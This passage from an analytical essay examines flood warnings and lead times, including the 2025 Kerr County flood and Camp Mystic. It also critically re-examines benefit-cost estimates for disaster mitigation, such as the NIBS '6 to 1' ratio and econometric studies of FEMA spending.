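A resident who read "more than 5 metres" would have needed to know what 3.7 metres looked like to see that the advice was wrong. On a six-point scale of knowing what to do, living through one earlier flood added 0.5 points and living through four or more added 1.5, while an official warning added 0.3 compared with no warning. Thieken and colleagues also found that people who knew what to do believed they had prevented more damage, whereas the source and content of the warning made no significant difference. This agrees with the earlier German result, although it relies on what people thought they had saved rather than on losses in euros.

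False alarms may have played a part. Forecasters had warned of heavy rain in parts of the region the week before, and no serious flood followed. Some respondents also complained that the most popular warning app had sent too many messages about Covid-19. In Simmons and Sutter's tornado regressions, a record of false alarms was associated with more casualties. That makes a similar effect plausible here, but the German survey doesn't estimate it.

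These percentages come from people who survived, used the internet and chose to answer. Only 0.5 percent of respondents were over 80, compared with about 7 percent of residents, and old people were heavily overrepresented among the dead. The share who had no warning, or did not know what to do, could be much higher among victims than among respondents. Thieken and colleagues say it is still unclear how many deaths the warning system's failures caused.

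The share of people who went unwarned also depended on the type of flood. In the slow river floods of 2006, 2011 and 2013, it was only about 5 to 10 percent in most affected states. In the fast floods of 2002, 2010 and 2016, the shares were similar to those of 2021. The weaknesses were therefore visible years earlier, in smaller floods that killed far fewer people.

Some of the delay occurred in government offices, not in households. In most German states, the head of the district has to declare an emergency. This elected politician is not required to have training in disaster management, and the district usually pays for the response. In Saxony, an emergency begins automatically when a flood forecast passes the highest warning level, so the state has chosen its threshold in the cost-loss model in advance.

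### Kerr County, July 2025

The Guadalupe River runs past holiday homes and summer camps in the hills of central Texas. Its South Fork rose more than 20 feet in about two hours early on July 4, 2025, according to Texas Public Radio's *UT San Antonio research team studies 2025 floods* (2026). At least 135 people died in the region, 117 of them in Kerr County. The Weather Service had announced a flood watch, which means that flooding is possible, at 1:18 p.m. on July 3, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026).

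| Time on July 4 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | Flash flood warning to mobile phones in parts of the county, including the village of Hunt |
| About 3:00 | River reaches flood stage at Hunt |
| 3:39 to 3:43 | Forecasters telephone the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office; nobody answers |
| 4:03 | Forecasters raise the warning to a flash flood emergency |
| 4:32 | Forecasters reach the sheriff's office |
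| 5:10 | River at Hunt peaks at 37.5 feet |
| 5:34 | Warning to phones along the river between Hunt and the city of Kerrville |
| About 6:00 | River reaches flood stage at Kerrville |
| 6:19 | Forecasters reach the emergency coordinator |

The lead time was 106 minutes at Hunt and 26 minutes at Kerrville, less than ten miles downstream. The Weather Service aims for an average of 65 minutes across all flash flood warnings. Its parent agency objects to using that average to judge a single flood, and it is right that one river can rise much faster than another.

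County officials did little overnight. The coordinator told legislators that he woke at about 5:30, when his counterpart in Kerrville called his wife, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). He and the county judge, who is the county's chief executive, testified that they had no idea what was coming. Only mayors and county judges can order an evacuation in Texas. The state's emergency chief told the same inquiry that no system ensures they get weather warnings, according to *Plans for flood warning system floundered before Hill Country floods* (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

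The clearest evidence on lead time comes from Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp near Hunt, where 25 campers, two counselors and the co-director died. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) concludes that between the warning at 1:14 a.m. and about 3:00 a.m., when the first cabin began to flood, everyone had ample time to walk the short distance to higher ground. But the camp's written plan told campers to stay in their cabins and wait for instructions. The director was awake and watching the weather, but he saw no danger to the cabins until the guard at the river gate radioed for help shortly before three. He and two other men began driving the girls out, a few cabins at a time. By the third trip the water was too high, and the river swept away his vehicle, probably with 13 campers and both counselors of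 one cabin inside.

At least 39 other adults were on the site with no assigned role, and nobody used the loudspeakers. Another hour of warning would probably have changed little, since the camp did not begin to move anyone during the first hour and three quarters. A rule to walk uphill at every flash flood warning, rehearsed once a session, would have taken almost no time or money. The state climatologist counted only two such warnings for the camp during the summer season in nearly 18 years, so the rule would have sent the girls uphill unnecessarily about twice in that time.

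The committees wrote with hindsight. At 1:14 nobody knew that the river would break its 1932 record. But under the cost-loss rule, even a very small probability justifies acting when acting means getting wet for half an hour and the possible loss is hundreds of children. If a plan fixes the response beforehand, a tired man doesn't have to estimate that probability at two in the morning.

### A second flood a year later

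On July 16, 2026, the region flooded again. A dozen counties got at least 12 inches of rain, with up to 28 in places, and three people died, compared with 139 the year before, according to Grist's *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system*. Its reporters attribute the lower death toll to earlier forecasts, new warning systems and a public that was more alert after the first disaster. Emergency responders also credited better tools and preparation, according to Martinez, Foxhall and Ashby (2026) in *Key differences spared Texas lives in second straight July flood*.

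Paul Welch, who lived in a motorhome on the river near the town of Comfort, had gone to bed reassured by a new website that tracks river levels. A neighbour's phone call woke him at about four. He and his partner took their papers, medicines and jewellery, moved the tractor, and went to the high ground where they had gathered in 2025. They survived, but lost a $130,000 motorhome and a shop full of new appliances. The call got them out, but they saved little property compared with what they lost, which fits the findings of the British surveys.

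Several things changed between the two floods, as with the two Meuse floods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of readiness. The heaviest rain in 2026 fell slightly to the northeast, according to KSAT's *They’ve been hit by two major floods in two years* (2026), so different stretches of river flooded worst. Kerr County had begun installing sirens in May. A new state law refused licences to youth camps with cabins on the floodplain, with narrow exceptions, which is mitigation, and required every camp to train its staff on an emergency plan, which is readiness. We cannot tell from the deaths how much each of these changes contributed, or how many lives the fear left by 2025 would have saved by itself.

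Fear of a disaster fades, and Texas has left gaps in its preparation for the next one. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), two bills meant to address the lack of required training for local emergency coordinators failed in 2025, and a year after the flood a Texas county or city could still hire a coordinator with no formal training.

### Paying people before the flood

Knowing what to do helps only people who can afford to do it. Kreibich and colleagues limit their findings to Germany and similar countries, where few people who took no emergency measures said it was because they were unable to. A poor family on a river delta may know that it should move its animals and buy food but have no money for either. Linda Speight, a flood forecaster at Oxford, argues in 360info that this lack of resources is a more critical limit than lead time. She says the Red Cross Climate Centre is developing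 ways to release aid when a flood is forecast, so that families can leave or get clean water before the water reaches them.

Such payments suit a randomised trial much better than warnings do. Nobody could ethically withhold a flood warning from half the villages on a river, but an aid agency with a fixed budget can draw lots to decide which villages it pays before the peak and which it pays afterwards. The draw makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways a survey doesn't measure, whereas the German matching has to assume that its groups are alike in those ways.

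A trial of early payment needs to give the same amount to families paid early and families paid later. Money helps a poor household whenever it arrives, so comparing early payment with no payment would mostly measure the value of aid rather than the value of paying early. A single flood is also only one test of timing, even with thousands of families in the trial, because they all face the same forecast and the same river.

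False alarms do less harm with cash payments than with evacuations, because a family that gets money before a flood that never comes still has the money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payment does 70 dollars' worth of good if it arrives just before a flood, 55 if it arrives just after one, and 45 if no flood follows. If a forecast gives a flood probability *p*, paying early does 70*p* + 45(1 − *p*) dollars' worth of good on average, while waiting for a real flood does 55. Paying early is better when *p* is above 40 percent. If the early payment did 95 dollars' worth of good, because it let a family save its only cow, the threshold would fall to 20 percent, and the agency could act on a less certain forecast made days sooner.

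## Benefit-cost studies of mitigation

People who argue for spending more on mitigation often say that a dollar spent now saves four dollars later, or six. Both figures come from the National Institute of Building Sciences, which Congress chartered to bring together experts from the building professions. In 2005, at the direction of Congress, the Institute estimated that the mitigation FEMA funded between 1993 and 2003 saved an average of 4 dollars per dollar. The figure of 6 comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), which covers more programmes and more kinds of mitigation. (A third figure in circulation, 15 to 1, comes from economists who compared recorded losses with government spending.)

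### Five ratios

The 2019 study has five headline ratios, one for each way of spending money on mitigation.

| Way of mitigating | Cost | Savings | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build to the 2018 model codes instead of 1990-era designs | $1.2 billion per year of construction | $13 billion | 11 |
| Build new buildings better than the code requires | $4 billion per year of construction | $16 billion | 4 |
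| Strengthen existing private buildings | $520 billion | $2,200 billion | 4 |
| Strengthen utilities and roads (case studies) | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 4 |
| Federal mitigation grants over 23 years | $27 billion | $160 billion | 6 |

The ratio of 11 is an average over almost three decades of stricter building codes, which added about 0.3 percent to the cost of construction. Hurricane wind requirements save about 10 dollars per dollar spent, earthquake requirements 12, and river flood requirements 6. The ratio of 11 does not measure what the newest changes save, which legislators would need to know when deciding whether to adopt the next edition of the code.

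The federal grants came from FEMA, the housing department and the Economic Development Administration. They paid to buy and demolish houses that often flood, and to install storm shutters, tornado safe rooms and earthquake bracing. The benefit-cost ratios are about 7 for river floods, 5 for wind, 3 for earthquakes and 3 for wildfires.

The rise from 4 to 6 is weak evidence that mitigation became a better investment after 2005, because the Institute changed its accounting. It assumed that a building lasts 75 years instead of 50. At the study's discount rate of 2.2 percent, that change alone raises the value of constant annual savings by 21 percent, which would turn a ratio of 4 into almost 5. The 2019 team also counted post-traumatic stress and insurers' overheads, which the 2005 team had left out. Counting the overheads adds another 0.4 to the ratio.

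### How to calculate a ratio

Most of the floods and storms that a project protects against have not happened yet, so the engineers calculated what it would save over its lifetime. For the grants, they took these steps:

1. Sort the grants into groups and draw a sample from each.
2. For each sampled project, estimate the *hazard curve*, which gives the yearly chance of each height of water, wind speed or strength of shaking at that place.
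3. Estimate the damage at each of those levels, with the measure and without it.
4. Multiply each difference by its yearly chance and add up the results to get the expected saving per year.
5. Add other losses avoided, such as injuries and lost business.
6. Convert 75 years of savings to a present value and divide by the cost.
7. Apply the average ratio in the sample to all the money spent on that hazard.

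Steps 2 to 4 are the same calculation Day used for the Susquehanna, with a raised or demolished house in place of a warning. The example below uses invented numbers for a new house that a builder could put on foundations two feet higher.

| Water above the original floor level | Yearly chance | Damage at the original height | Damage two feet higher | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
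| 1 foot | 1 percent | $40,000 | $0 | $400 |
| 3 feet | 0.4 percent | $80,000 | $40,000 | $160 |
| 6 feet | 0.1 percent | $120,000 | $95,000 | $25 |

The expected saving in property damage is 585 dollars a year. Suppose the family also avoids 75 dollars a year in expected hotel and rent bills while the house is under repair. Lower losses also reduce the part of the premium that covers the insurer's staff and profit, by perhaps 40 dollars a year.

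US agencies also put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death, and the Institute's totals imply about 10 million dollars for each death avoided. If the higher floor cuts the family's risk of a death by one in 100,000 a year, that is worth another 100 dollars a year.

The savings total 800 dollars a year. At a discount rate of 2.2 percent, one dollar saved every year for 75 years has a present value of 36.6 dollars, so the savings are worth about 29,300 dollars. If the extra height costs 6,000 dollars, the benefit-cost ratio is 4.9. Counting only avoided property damage, it would be 3.6.

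For businesses and public buildings, the engineers added two more kinds of loss. Business interruption is the income a firm loses while it is closed, plus the income its suppliers and customers lose, which the team estimated with a model of how industries buy from each other. Loss of service is the harm to a community when a fire station or hospital stops working. Preventing it accounts for a third of the savings from the earthquake grants, more than any other item.

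The team left out damage to ecosystems and the loss of family photographs, pets and a community's way of life because it could not put a price on them. The Institute therefore argues that its ratios are too low. Those omissions do lower the ratios, but the ratios could still be too high if the engineers overvalued the items they counted.

### Injuries make up the largest share

Two fact sheets from the National Institute of Building Sciences and the Institute's later collection itemize the savings from the grants. Of the $5.76 saved per dollar spent, $2.49 comes from avoided deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress, and $2.12 from avoided property damage. Most of the rest comes from avoided living expenses, lost business and insurance costs. The table shows how each ratio changes when some of these items are left out.

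| Hazard | Spent | Saved | Ratio | Ratio without deaths, injuries and stress | Ratio with property damage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | $11.5 billion | $82 billion | 7.1 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Wind | $13.6 billion | $70 billion | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Earthquake | $2.2 billion | $5.7 billion | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Wildfire | $56 million | $173 million | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| All grants | $27.4 billion | $157.9 billion | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

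The wind ratio depends almost entirely on how one values safety, while the flood ratio hardly does, since avoided deaths, injuries and stress are only 6 percent of the savings from flood grants. Half of all the grant money went to wind projects, which would have saved about 60 cents per dollar if avoided casualties were not counted.

Most of the casualty savings come from injuries. The Institute estimates that the grants will eventually prevent 600 deaths, a million injuries and 4,000 cases of post-traumatic stress, together worth 68 billion dollars. The total value it puts on injuries is roughly 10 times the value it puts on deaths, so injuries and stress make up about 62 billion dollars of the total, or around 62,000 dollars per injury. Perhaps nine in ten of these injuries would not need hospital treatment. The average could be this high if the serious tenth are very costly, but the result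 is sensitive to an injury value that few readers of the "6 to 1" ratio know about. If each injury were worth half as much, the ratio would fall from 5.1 to 3.1 for wind grants and from 5.8 to 4.6 for all grants. If injuries and stress were given no value, the wind grants would only break even.

This helps to explain a disagreement about tornado safe rooms. Simmons, the tornado economist, thought public subsidies for them were too expensive for the lives they save, while the Institute estimates an average benefit-cost ratio of 4.25 for a safe room in a house. If the wind grants account for the same share of prevented deaths as of casualty savings, they prevent about 550 deaths, at 25 million dollars each. The Institute's own totals imply that preventing a death is worth only about 10 million dollars, so on deaths alone it would agree with Simmons. It reaches a different conclusion because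 it also counts hundreds of thousands of nonfatal injuries.

Safe rooms have higher benefit-cost ratios in buildings that people also use for other purposes. The ratio averages 8 for large rooms such as school gymnasiums and cafeterias, where the only extra cost is strengthening the walls and roof. A hospital shelter probably protects people at any time.

### What the discount rate does

The 2.2 percent rate is the Institute's estimate of the cost of borrowing after inflation. The White House budget office asks agencies to use 3 or 7 percent, and FEMA has returned to 7. The Institute tested higher rates for new buildings that exceed the code. The last row of the table is a rough calculation for the grants, assuming the savings arrive evenly over 75 years.

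| Measure | About 2.2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher floors in new coastal houses | 7.3 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Stronger new buildings against hurricane wind | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Stronger new buildings against earthquakes | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| All federal grants (rough calculation) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

All of these measures still pass a benefit-cost test at a 7 percent discount rate, which supports the Institute's claim that mitigation is cost-effective at any reasonable rate, but the margin is much smaller. By the same rough calculation, the earthquake grants would have a ratio of 1.0 at 7 percent, so about half of them could be a poor use of money.

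The benefit-cost ratio for earthquake strengthening of new buildings falls less than the others at the higher discount rate because the engineers also changed the plan. At 7 percent, it no longer pays to strengthen buildings as much or in as many places, so they cut spending from $1.23 billion to $0.79 billion and kept the most cost-effective work. If they had kept the original plan, the ratio would have fallen to about 1.4. A ratio that falls little at a higher discount rate may therefore reflect a smaller programme.

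Other assumptions move the results less than the discount rate does. For hurricane wind, doubling the assumed building life from 50 to 100 years raises the ratio only from 4.4 to 5.8, because savings that far in the future count for little today. Location matters more than building life. A change of 5 miles an hour in the wind speed that engineers design for moves the ratio from 5.3 down to 3.5 or up to 8.0. Design wind speeds vary by about 10 miles an hour across a typical coastal county, so two identical houses, one on the beach and one at the inland end, can have quite different ratios.

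The Institute ran no new tests of this kind on the grants because it considered them unnecessary. The 2005 study had found similar results, and above-code building had passed every test. But above-code building is a different kind of spending. Avoided injuries and deaths make up 18 percent of the savings from stronger buildings in earthquakes, compared with 89 percent of the savings from wind grants. Testing floor heights or wind speeds in new houses doesn't show how much the estimated savings from wind grants depend on the value assigned to an injury.

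### The average and the next dollar

FEMA is allowed to fund only cost-effective mitigation projects, so most grants in the sample had passed a benefit-cost test before they were studied. If that test was reasonably accurate, their average benefit-cost ratio had to be above 1. That average is weak evidence about projects that failed the test or were never proposed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has ten possible projects that cost $1 million each, with benefit-cost ratios of 15, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. With $5 million, it funds the best five, and their average ratio is 8.8. The next $1 million would save $4 million. If the state had already funded the best nine, their average ratio would still be 6, but the tenth project would save only $500,000, half its cost.

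Screening can also make a mediocre programme look good. Suppose 100 proposed projects would each really save 80 cents per dollar spent, but the estimates are off by 40 cents, half of them too high and half too low. The agency funds the 50 projects that appear to save $1.20. Researchers who later evaluate those projects with the same software will find $1.20 again, although the real figure is 80 cents. The Institute's team used FEMA's Benefit-Cost Analysis Tool, the software that applicants use to pass the test, for some of its estimates. Errors in that tool would carry over from the screening to the evaluation, though an error large enough to turn a loss into a ratio of 6 seems unlikely.

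The study examines the return on each additional dollar more carefully in its part on new buildings. For each place, the engineers considered raising the floor or strengthening the frame one step at a time, and stopped at the last step that still saved more than it cost. For new houses on the most exposed coasts, this gives the average benefit-cost ratio at the first step and at the stopping point.

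| State | One foot above the code | At the stopping point | Average ratio of the steps in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 31.1 | 11.7 (nine feet above the code) | 9.3 |
| Texas | 20.2 | 9.1 (seven feet) | 7.3 |
| New York | 6.7 | 3.8 (five feet) | 3.1 |

The last column is based on the assumption that each extra foot costs the same. In every state the first foot returns at least twice as much per dollar as the later ones, so a higher building standard in Alabama would return less than 31 to 1.

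In most places the best amount of extra spending is zero. For earthquakes, the current code is already strong enough, in economic terms, in about 2,700 counties, where three quarters of the population live. Building above it saves more than it costs in about 400 counties. For wildfires, only 21 percent of the 47,870 census blocks studied have a benefit-cost ratio above 1, and 2 percent have a ratio above 8. The headline ratio of 4 for building above the code includes only the places where the savings exceed the cost, so it applies to a well-targeted rule, and a uniform national rule would have a lower ratio.

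Supporters of mitigation can reply that many good projects remain. The Institute estimates that Americans could spend 520 billion dollars on strengthening existing private buildings and get back 4 dollars for each dollar spent. Federal grants have averaged about 1.2 billion dollars a year, so at that pace the work would take more than 400 years. If that estimate is even half right, the next dollar would still return more than it costs, provided officials choose projects well. However, this reply depends on the same models as the original ratio.

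The choice of project matters a great deal. Raising an existing house returns about 2 dollars per dollar, against 6 for building a new one a foot higher. To protect existing homes against earthquakes, people can buy straps for 10 to 20 dollars and fit them in an hour or two, while strengthening an apartment building can cost about 9 dollars a square foot. The ratios also vary widely:

- strapping a water heater to the building frame, 24 to 1, mostly because it prevents fires after an earthquake;
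- securing bookcases to the wall, 13 to 1;
- strengthening the weak ground floor of a wooden apartment building, 12 to 1;
- fixing televisions and monitors to their stands, 2 to 1.

Federal earthquake grants, which pay for larger works on public buildings, return about $3 for every dollar spent. Money for straps and brackets might return more, but the difficulty is getting millions of people to spend an hour installing them.

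### Savings that nobody has observed

Researchers could check a ratio as high as 6 against actual losses. The Institute estimates that the 23 years of grants reduced expected disaster losses by 4.14 billion dollars a year, enough to pay for the grants in under seven years. The flood grants would pay for themselves in about five years, or eight counting only property damage. If the estimates are right, researchers comparing bought-out streets with similar streets nearby should find large savings within a decade or two.

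The Institute's own checks are much looser. Floods and storms killed about 100 people a year in the United States from 2006 to 2010, and the long-term average may be closer to 200 because of Hurricane Katrina. The team compared this with its estimate of about 30 deaths avoided for each year of grants and concluded that the estimate was reasonable to within an order of magnitude. This check rules out an absurd result, but an estimate three times too high could still pass.

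The Institute's estimate of 1,600 injuries per death was compared with figures from the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California. Researchers estimated that for each death there, about 250 people were treated in hospital for injuries, 500 were treated elsewhere and almost 7,000 treated themselves. The Institute's estimate falls within this very wide range. But 91 percent of the casualty savings come from wind grants, and tornadoes may injure people in different ways from earthquakes. Because injuries account for more than a third of all the savings, the injury estimate is the weakest part of the 6 to 1 estimate.

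Individual success stories do not fill the gap. According to the Institute, Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening its brewery in Van Nuys, California, and saved $2 billion when the Northridge earthquake struck soon afterwards, or about $180 for each dollar spent. People tell this story because the earthquake came, but an estimate of the return also has to include firms that strengthened buildings no earthquake has tested.

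A newer analysis of FEMA's buyouts has the same difficulty, because nobody directly observes how often a demolished house would have flooded again. *Does government-assisted relocation help households* uses a median purchase price of $87,160 per property, plus demolition and administrative costs. Its sensitivity tests vary how much a buyout reduces risk, how much damage a flood does and the discount rate. It evaluates flood frequency separately, against three benchmarks.

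The benefit-cost ratio depends heavily on that frequency. Suppose each flood would do 100,000 dollars of damage. Over 75 years at a 2.2 percent discount rate, buying the house for 87,160 dollars breaks even if it would have flooded once every 42 years. At 7 percent, it would have to flood once every 16 years. For the property savings alone to reach the 4.6 dollars per dollar in the Institute's flood estimate, the house would have to flood about once every nine years, even at the lower rate. Some American houses do flood that often, and a high ratio would be justified for a programme that bought only those. The Institute's sample for river floods consisted of buyouts and demolitions, and the team applied the resulting ratio of 7 to all 11.5 billion dollars of flood grants.

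The ratio of 11 for adopting modern codes also depends on whether builders follow the code, which is unobserved. *Benefit–Cost Analysis for Earthquake-Resilient Building Design and Retrofit*, a review of the American literature, lists code implementation and enforcement among the factors that benefit-cost analyses still need to include. If, for example, a fifth of builders ignored the requirements to cut costs, the total saving might fall by a fifth while the ratio stayed near 11, because costs would fall too. If they paid for the stronger design but installed it badly, the ratio would fall.

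### Who paid for the studies

Most of the Institute's funding for this work came from organisations with an interest in the results. FEMA funded the part on federal grants and above-code building, according to the National Institute of Building Sciences. The International Code Council, which writes and sells model codes, funded the part on adopting them, together with an insurance industry institute, a fire protection association and the American Institute of Architects. The Economic Development Administration funded the part on utilities and roads, which drew on the agency's own grants. The housing department, whose grants are also in the study, funded the 2019 edition.

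The Institute says that the funders supplied data and advice and that the study was independent. The study's calculations are also open enough for a critic to redo them, as was done above. Still, the funders' interests are a reason to look closely at choices that a neutral analyst might have made differently. The study assumed a longer building life than the 2005 study and counted more items, and these changes all raised the ratio. It ran no new sensitivity tests on the grants, so its most quoted figure did not get the closest scrutiny.

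### Who pays and who gains

The 6 to 1 ratio counts everyone's savings, including those of people who did not pay for the mitigation. The return to the federal government alone is much lower. The Institute estimates that all the mitigation it studied saves the Treasury $920 million a year, of which $760 million comes from the grants. Over 75 years at a 2.2 percent discount rate, $760 million a year has a present value of about $28 billion, almost exactly what the grants cost. The Treasury therefore roughly recovers its spending, and the other five-sixths of the savings go to homeowners, tenants, businesses, insurers and people who would otherwise have been hurt.

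The Treasury estimate is crude. The team assumed that mitigation reduces federal disaster spending by the same percentage as total disaster losses, 8.6 percent. It calculated that percentage by dividing by the average loss in three sample years, when losses ranged from 35 to 80 billion dollars. But even if the true saving were half as large, the grants would cost the budget much less than 27 billion dollars in the long run.

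Private owners face the opposite problem, because they pay the whole cost and receive only some of the savings. Strengthening an apartment building with a weak ground floor has a benefit-cost ratio of 12. If half of the savings are avoided damage to the owner's property, her own ratio is 6. If she also borrows at 7 percent and expects to sell in ten years, each dollar saved per year is worth 7 dollars to her today, compared with 36.6 in the Institute's calculation, and her ratio falls to 1.2. Since she would also have builders in the garage for a month, she might reasonably do nothing. She would do better if buyers paid more for a strengthened building, but the Institute lists the effect on resale value as an open question.

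Counting savings in dollars also favours people with more valuable property. A flood that ruins a $600,000 house does more measurable damage than one that ruins a $100,000 house, although the family in the cheaper house may have no savings or insurance. An agency that ranked projects strictly by their benefit-cost ratios would tend to protect expensive houses first, unless protecting them cost proportionately more. The Institute acknowledges that disasters hit disadvantaged people harder, and asks how benefit-cost analysis could better account for that.

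## Statistical studies of disaster spending

The engineers at the National Institute of Building Sciences calculated how much mitigation should save. Economists can also compare the public money each county received with the damage it later suffered. This avoids most of the engineers' assumptions, but it is hard to tell whether a county lost less because of the money or because the weather was mild.

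Two biases distort a simple comparison of spending and losses. Governments spend more in dangerous places, so counties with more flood protection also tend to have more floods, which makes protection look less effective than it is. Governments also spend more after a disaster, which makes protection look more effective than it is. Suppose a county normally loses $10 million over four years, but one bad storm raises that to $50 million. The federal government then pays for a levee, and losses over the next four years return to $10 million. The levee seems to have saved $40 million, even if the water never reached it. Statisticians call this return to normal *regression to the mean*.

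### Fifteen dollars for one

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated that a dollar spent before disasters saves about 15 dollars. They sorted federal payments to American counties from 1985 to 2004 into relief and preparedness. Their preparedness category covers both mitigation and readiness: flood control works, beach protection, hazard mitigation grants, flood maps, firefighter training and contingency plans. Their data on property and crop damage came from a national disaster database.

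They divided the period by presidential elections and counted the three years before each one. Their regression relates damage in one election cycle to preparation spending in the previous two. It compares each county with itself at other times, which removes the effect of any constant danger, and it controls for earlier damage to account for regression to the mean. Controlling for earlier damage reduced the estimated effect of spending by about a fifth.

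In the version they used for the dollar figures, 1 percent more spending on preparation reduced later damage by 0.105 percent. They converted this into dollars as follows:

- Preparation spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1 percent more costs $6.7 million.
- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105 percent less saves $49.4 million.
- The saving is therefore $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle.

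Levees and strengthened buildings still work after four years, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later four-year cycles. They assumed that interest is 4 percent a year and that the protection wears out by 6 percent a year. Each cycle's saving is then worth about 68 percent of the one before. The first is worth 5.00 dollars today, the second 3.39 and the third 2.30, and the whole series adds up to about 15 dollars. At a 7 percent interest rate, the total would be about 11 dollars.

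The standard error on the 0.105 is 0.042, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.19, or 3 to 27 dollars saved per dollar spent. The true interval is probably wider, because Healy and Malhotra's calculation treats counties as independent, although one hurricane can hit dozens of them. The conversion to dollars also assumes that preparation reduces damage from the worst disasters by the same percentage as damage from ordinary ones. A few catastrophes cause much of the $47 billion, so if levees mostly stop moderate floods, the saving is smaller.

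Healy and Malhotra also looked separately at spending that mainly improves the response to a disaster, such as training for emergency crews, and found no measurable effect on damage. This is only weak evidence against such spending, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a larger effect than the one they found for preparation as a whole, and their data leave out deaths and injuries, which training may do more to prevent.

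### What the next dollar would save

Healy and Malhotra say that their figure is an average return, and that the marginal return will be somewhat lower if governments fund the most urgent projects first. Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much lower. It uses the logarithm of spending per person plus one dollar, so each extra dollar does less good than the last. The table applies the formula to a county with damage of $167 per person in a cycle, the national average before the 2000 election.

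| Already spent per person over two cycles | Damage avoided in one cycle by one more dollar per person |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $11.80 |
| $2.50 (about the national average) | $4.40 |
| $10 | $1.50 |

At the average level of spending, the next dollar saves $4.40 in one cycle. The paper gives $7.37 because Healy and Malhotra treated their result as a plain percentage when they converted it. Over all later cycles, the next dollar would save about $9. The decline down the table comes largely from the choice of formula, so it illustrates diminishing returns but does not measure them.

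### Percentages and dollars

*The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses* (Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber, 2017) compares FEMA's spending before and after hurricanes. It finds that 1 percent more annual spending on risk reduction and warning reduces property losses by 0.21 percent, while 1 percent more on recovery and clean-up reduces them by 0.12 percent. Spending after one hurricane can reduce the damage from the next, for instance when a town repairs a damaged levee.

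The return on spending before hurricanes has been described as almost twice the return on spending afterwards. That is correct for a 1 percent increase in each kind of spending, but 1 percent of a small budget is much less money than 1 percent of a large one. An agency deciding where to put its next million dollars needs to know the saving per dollar.

The conversion requires the size of each budget. An earlier conference version of the work, Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber (2014), in *The Effects of Adaptation Measures on Hurricane Induced Property Losses*, says that a rule caps mitigation before disasters at 15 percent of FEMA's spending. Suppose that FEMA spends $1 billion a year, with 15 percent of it before hurricanes, and that hurricanes do $10 billion of damage. (Both totals are invented.)

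| | Before hurricanes | After hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $150 million | $850 million |
| Cost of 1 percent more | $1.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Damage avoided | $21 million | $12 million |
| Saved per extra dollar | $14 | $1.40 |

The two figures in the last row depend on the invented totals, but their ratio does not. With a 15 percent share, a dollar spent before hurricanes saves ten times as much as a dollar spent afterwards. If the share is lower than the cap, the advantage of spending beforehand is larger. These comparisons hold only if the capped spending is what the 2017 paper counts as risk reduction, which is uncertain.

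The 2014 version found effects of about 0.13 percent for each type of programme and concluded that FEMA should be indifferent between them because their returns per dollar were similar. But by the same arithmetic, equal percentages would make spending before a disaster almost six times as effective per dollar. The mitigation estimate also rose from about 0.13 to 0.21 percent between the two versions, so it may depend a good deal on how the researchers sorted the programmes.

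Healy and Malhotra found that relief had no significant effect on later damage. Their relief category includes payments to farmers for lost crops and livestock, which are unlikely to reduce later damage, so the two results do not clearly conflict.

### Comparing counties with similar risks

The January 2022 revision of Petkov's *Public Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021) estimates each county's risk directly, because comparing a county with itself over time works poorly when the period is short. A dangerous county can go 15 years without a hurricane and look safe. The paper uses machine learning to predict losses based on past disaster declarations, the share of houses in flood zones and about 40 characteristics of the population and housing.

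Petkov studied 904 counties in 14 coastal states from 2000 to 2020. He added up each county's federal mitigation grants and its own spending on natural resources, which includes flood control and drainage. He then compared the top 5 percent of spenders with similar counties that spent less. The heavy spenders put an average of 0.55 percent of their yearly output into protection. In his preferred comparison, their losses over the next five years were lower by 0.62 percent of output, so each dollar spent saved $1.13.

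| Counties compared with the heavy spenders | Saved per dollar within five years |
|---|---|
| All others in the same state | $0.83 |
| Those with similar risk (three ways of grouping) | $0.60, $0.72 or $0.93 |
| Those with similar risk, income and population | $1.13 |

The spending pays for itself within five years only in the last comparison. Petkov prefers this comparison because richer households may protect their own homes, which would hide the benefit of public works if the comparison counties were richer. This is reasonable, but matching on income and population nearly doubles the estimated benefit of the same spending, so other, unmeasured differences between counties could matter as much.

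To measure savings over a longer time, Petkov related losses from 2010 onwards to spending in the previous 15 to 20 years and found that each dollar saved close to 3 dollars. This is nearer to the engineering studies' estimate of 4 to 6 dollars, although his method has almost nothing in common with theirs.

The results for smaller groups are much less stable. In medium-risk counties a dollar of total spending saves about 2.5 dollars, while in high-risk counties heavy spending does not measurably reduce losses. But when Petkov separates federal from local money, moderate federal spending in high-risk counties appears to save 57 dollars per dollar. That would mean avoiding losses of 6.3 percent of a county's output over three five-year periods. Losses in high-risk counties average at most about 1.5 percent per period, or 4.5 percent over three, so they would have had to be more than twice as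 high without these modest grants. This is hard to believe, and the estimate is only marginally significant.

Petkov measures spending as a yearly average but describes losses as a five-year average in one place and a five-year total in another. If they are totals, the ratios should be a fifth as large, or about 20 cents within five years and 60 cents over 20 years. He says that a dollar represents the same share of output in both measures, which suggests that losses are yearly averages, but this is worth checking before relying on the $3 figure.

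### A dune and a levee

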